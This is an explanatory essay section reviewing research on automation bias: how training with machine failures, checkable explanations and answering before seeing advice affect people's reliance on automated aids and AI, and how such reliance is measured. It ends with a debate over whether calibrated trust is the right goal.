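People who have only heard that a machine can fail may behave differently from people who have seen it happen. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two groups using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

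The simulation hid tank levels, flow rates and other readings until the operator clicked on them, and then showed each one for 10 seconds. This let the computer record exactly what operators looked at. To score how well they checked a diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify it and calculated what share of them each operator had opened.

The results cover 23 engineering students, all of whom had heard that the aid might fail. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in a training session. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one. It later missed another and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

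| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Share of needed readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The first group apparently learned from a single failure in the main session what the others had learned in training. But a first failure during training does no harm, which matters most where a real failure could be a disaster.

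But practice with missed faults did not make the students check diagnoses more carefully. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, people who practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Trainees therefore need to experience each kind of failure. Bahner and colleagues note that these results conflict with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust of one function spreads to another in the same component.

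Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had already seen it fail, 2 followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20%). Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between made no significant difference.

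Seeing a failure reduced automation bias but did not prevent it, as two students still followed the wrong diagnosis. These results are therefore consistent with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training cannot prevent the bias. The experiments lasted only hours, so they cannot show whether people would keep checking through years of correct diagnoses.

Practice can teach people the wrong error rate, too. If a machine fails once in 10,000 uses, trainees who see it fail twice in ten practice runs may become far too suspicious. Instructors should tell them how often it fails in real use.

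### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can help people catch a machine's errors if following it takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with mazes. Online participants chose which of four exits led out of each maze, with suggestions from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the system's path highlighted, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

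In the main study of 340 people, the highlighted path reduced how often they accepted wrong suggestions, but only in the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. People could easily solve the smallest ones without it.

Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than giving no explanation, probably because people still had to trace them through the maze. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

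These results fit the rule that a check is worth making when p × L × d is greater than c. In one study, participants could earn a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check corrects 90% of its errors, the check is worth

0.2 × 50 cents × 0.9 = 9 cents

At the study's usual pay of $12 an hour, a minute spent solving the maze costs 20 cents, but ten seconds spent following a highlighted path costs about 3 cents. Only following the highlighted path is worth the time. The 90% figure and both times are invented.

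Vasconcelos et al. also found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents instead of 1 cent. But highlighting the path had more than twice the effect of raising the bonus, according to the study's statistical estimates.

Most explanations are harder to check than a path through a maze. The melanoma system highlighted the parts of each photograph that most influenced its prediction, but most people cannot tell from this whether the prediction is right. An AI system can also give convincing reasons for a wrong answer, whereas in the maze study the researchers made sure every wrong path visibly crossed a wall.

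Explanations that people cannot check may persuade them even when the AI is wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues report that in a study by Gagan Bansal and others, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Bansal's group also tried showing explanations only when the AI was confident, to avoid making its less confident answers more persuasive. Even accurate information can make it harder to judge a machine. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw more of how a model worked became worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

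### Answering before the machine does

Some designs make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. They can then compare the advice with their own answer, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Other designs make people wait for the advice or ask for it. Researchers call all of these designs cognitive forcing.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which cognitive forcing designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice from an AI more than simple explanations did. Even so, people working with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. Cognitive forcing can make people look harder at advice that they may still lack the knowledge to judge.

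Judging each case before seeing the aid's answer also takes time. If the bank employee spends 30 seconds on each of 100 cheques, this adds 50 minutes of work. The extra work could correct at most 10 errors, which is at least five minutes for each one. With a better aid that makes only five errors, two of which the employee would catch, each correction takes 25 minutes.

People who use an aid to save time may also resent having to work out their own answer first, and some may click on any answer just to see the advice. A designer could ask for an answer first only when the aid's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious, but people would then miss the errors that the aid makes with high confidence on routine cases.

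A reminder is less intrusive. In another study that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, showing people a message that they were spending less time than expected reading an explanation helped them calibrate their trust.

### What the measures miss

Research on these methods has had mixed results. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, a method improved people's reliance on AI in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The methods that helped included cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference, which conflicts with some of the studies in Mehrotra and colleagues' review.

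One reason for such conflicts is that researchers measure different things. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, about 40% of the papers they reviewed relied on what people said about their trust, 26% on what people did and 20% on both.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What people say about the machine | Reported trust can rise while decisions stay the same. |
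| Agreement rate | How often people's final answers match the machine's | People may have reached the same answers on their own. |
| Delegation | How often people let the machine do the task | They may be busy and not especially trusting. |
| Accuracy | How often the final decision is right | People who blindly follow a very good machine score well. |
| Information opened | What people look at before deciding | They may look without taking it in. |

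Reichenbach and colleagues found two of these problems in the same experiment. After an early failure, students' trust ratings fell sharply and then partly recovered, but their checking did not decline. They opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not seen the aid fail. If the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they might have thought the effect of the failure was wearing off.

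The record of which readings the students opened was also imperfect. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw.

Asking people several questions about their trust does not necessarily reveal more than asking one. Ventura and colleagues had people rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants may have been answering much the same question three times.

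Many studies also set a low standard for calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers and found that the most common test was whether people trusted a more reliable machine more than a less reliable one. Suppose people rate their trust at 9 out of 10 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and 8 out of 10 for one that is right half the time. They would pass this test even though they trust the second machine far too much.

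The term "over-reliance" has more than one meaning. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments counted every case in which someone's final answer matched wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing it. By that measure, a bank employee who never looked at the aid would count as over-relying on it in 5 of the aid's 15 errors. Another 10 experiments left out such cases and looked at whether people gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice, which would give the same employee a score of zero.

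Answering before seeing the machine's advice can also reduce over-reliance, so experiments that require it may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in everyday use. Field studies could help settle this, but Wischnewski and colleagues found none among the 96 papers they reviewed.

A company could therefore add friendly explanations to its product and find that customers trust the product more and agree with it more often. But the company wouldn't know whether customers had become better at using the product or just easier to mislead.

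### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers use calibrated trust as a goal far too widely. In their imagined example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches, and an AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the length, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

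The hiker's trust in the tool's answer was justified, but we can't judge the decision from that alone. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol think studies of trust leave out such choices by reducing the decision to whether to accept the AI's answer. They also object that calibration requires a correct answer to compare the machine's answer with, and many real decisions do not have one.

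The best reply comes from decision theory. Ziyang Guo and colleagues propose measuring reliance against the best decision that someone could make with the available information, given the value of each possible outcome. Suppose the left path takes 40 minutes and carries a 10% risk of injury, while the right path takes 60 minutes and carries a 2% risk. If the hiker considers an injury as bad as losing 600 minutes, the expected costs are:

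left: 40 + (0.10 × 600) = 100 minutes

right: 60 + (0.02 × 600) = 72 minutes

The hiker should go right, even though the tool is correct that the left path is shorter. On this view, the mistake was to treat an answer about distance as an answer about which path to take. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity leads to the same conclusion, because a hiker can trust the tool to measure paths without trusting it to judge their safety.

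Benk and Sokol answer that such calculations work only once someone has settled the options, the possible outcomes and how much each one matters. They accept calibrated trust as a useful goal for problems like that, such as getting €200 from a cash machine or diagnosing a fault in a simulated spacecraft. But a hiker in fog may not know the risk of injury, or may never think of turning back.

The objection shows that calibrated trust is not enough for a good decision, but people still need to know which of a machine's answers to believe. The objection is more serious when advice changes what a person wants. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may come to value money or free time differently during the conversation, and then judge the advice by the new values. There may be no fixed standard for judging whether this person trusted the chatbot too much.

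Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to recommend an answer and also help people work out their goals and options and choose a way of deciding. They do not test such a system, and they admit it would be hard to judge one by the quality of the decision process alone, since most people would not call the hiker's choice a success after the head injury.
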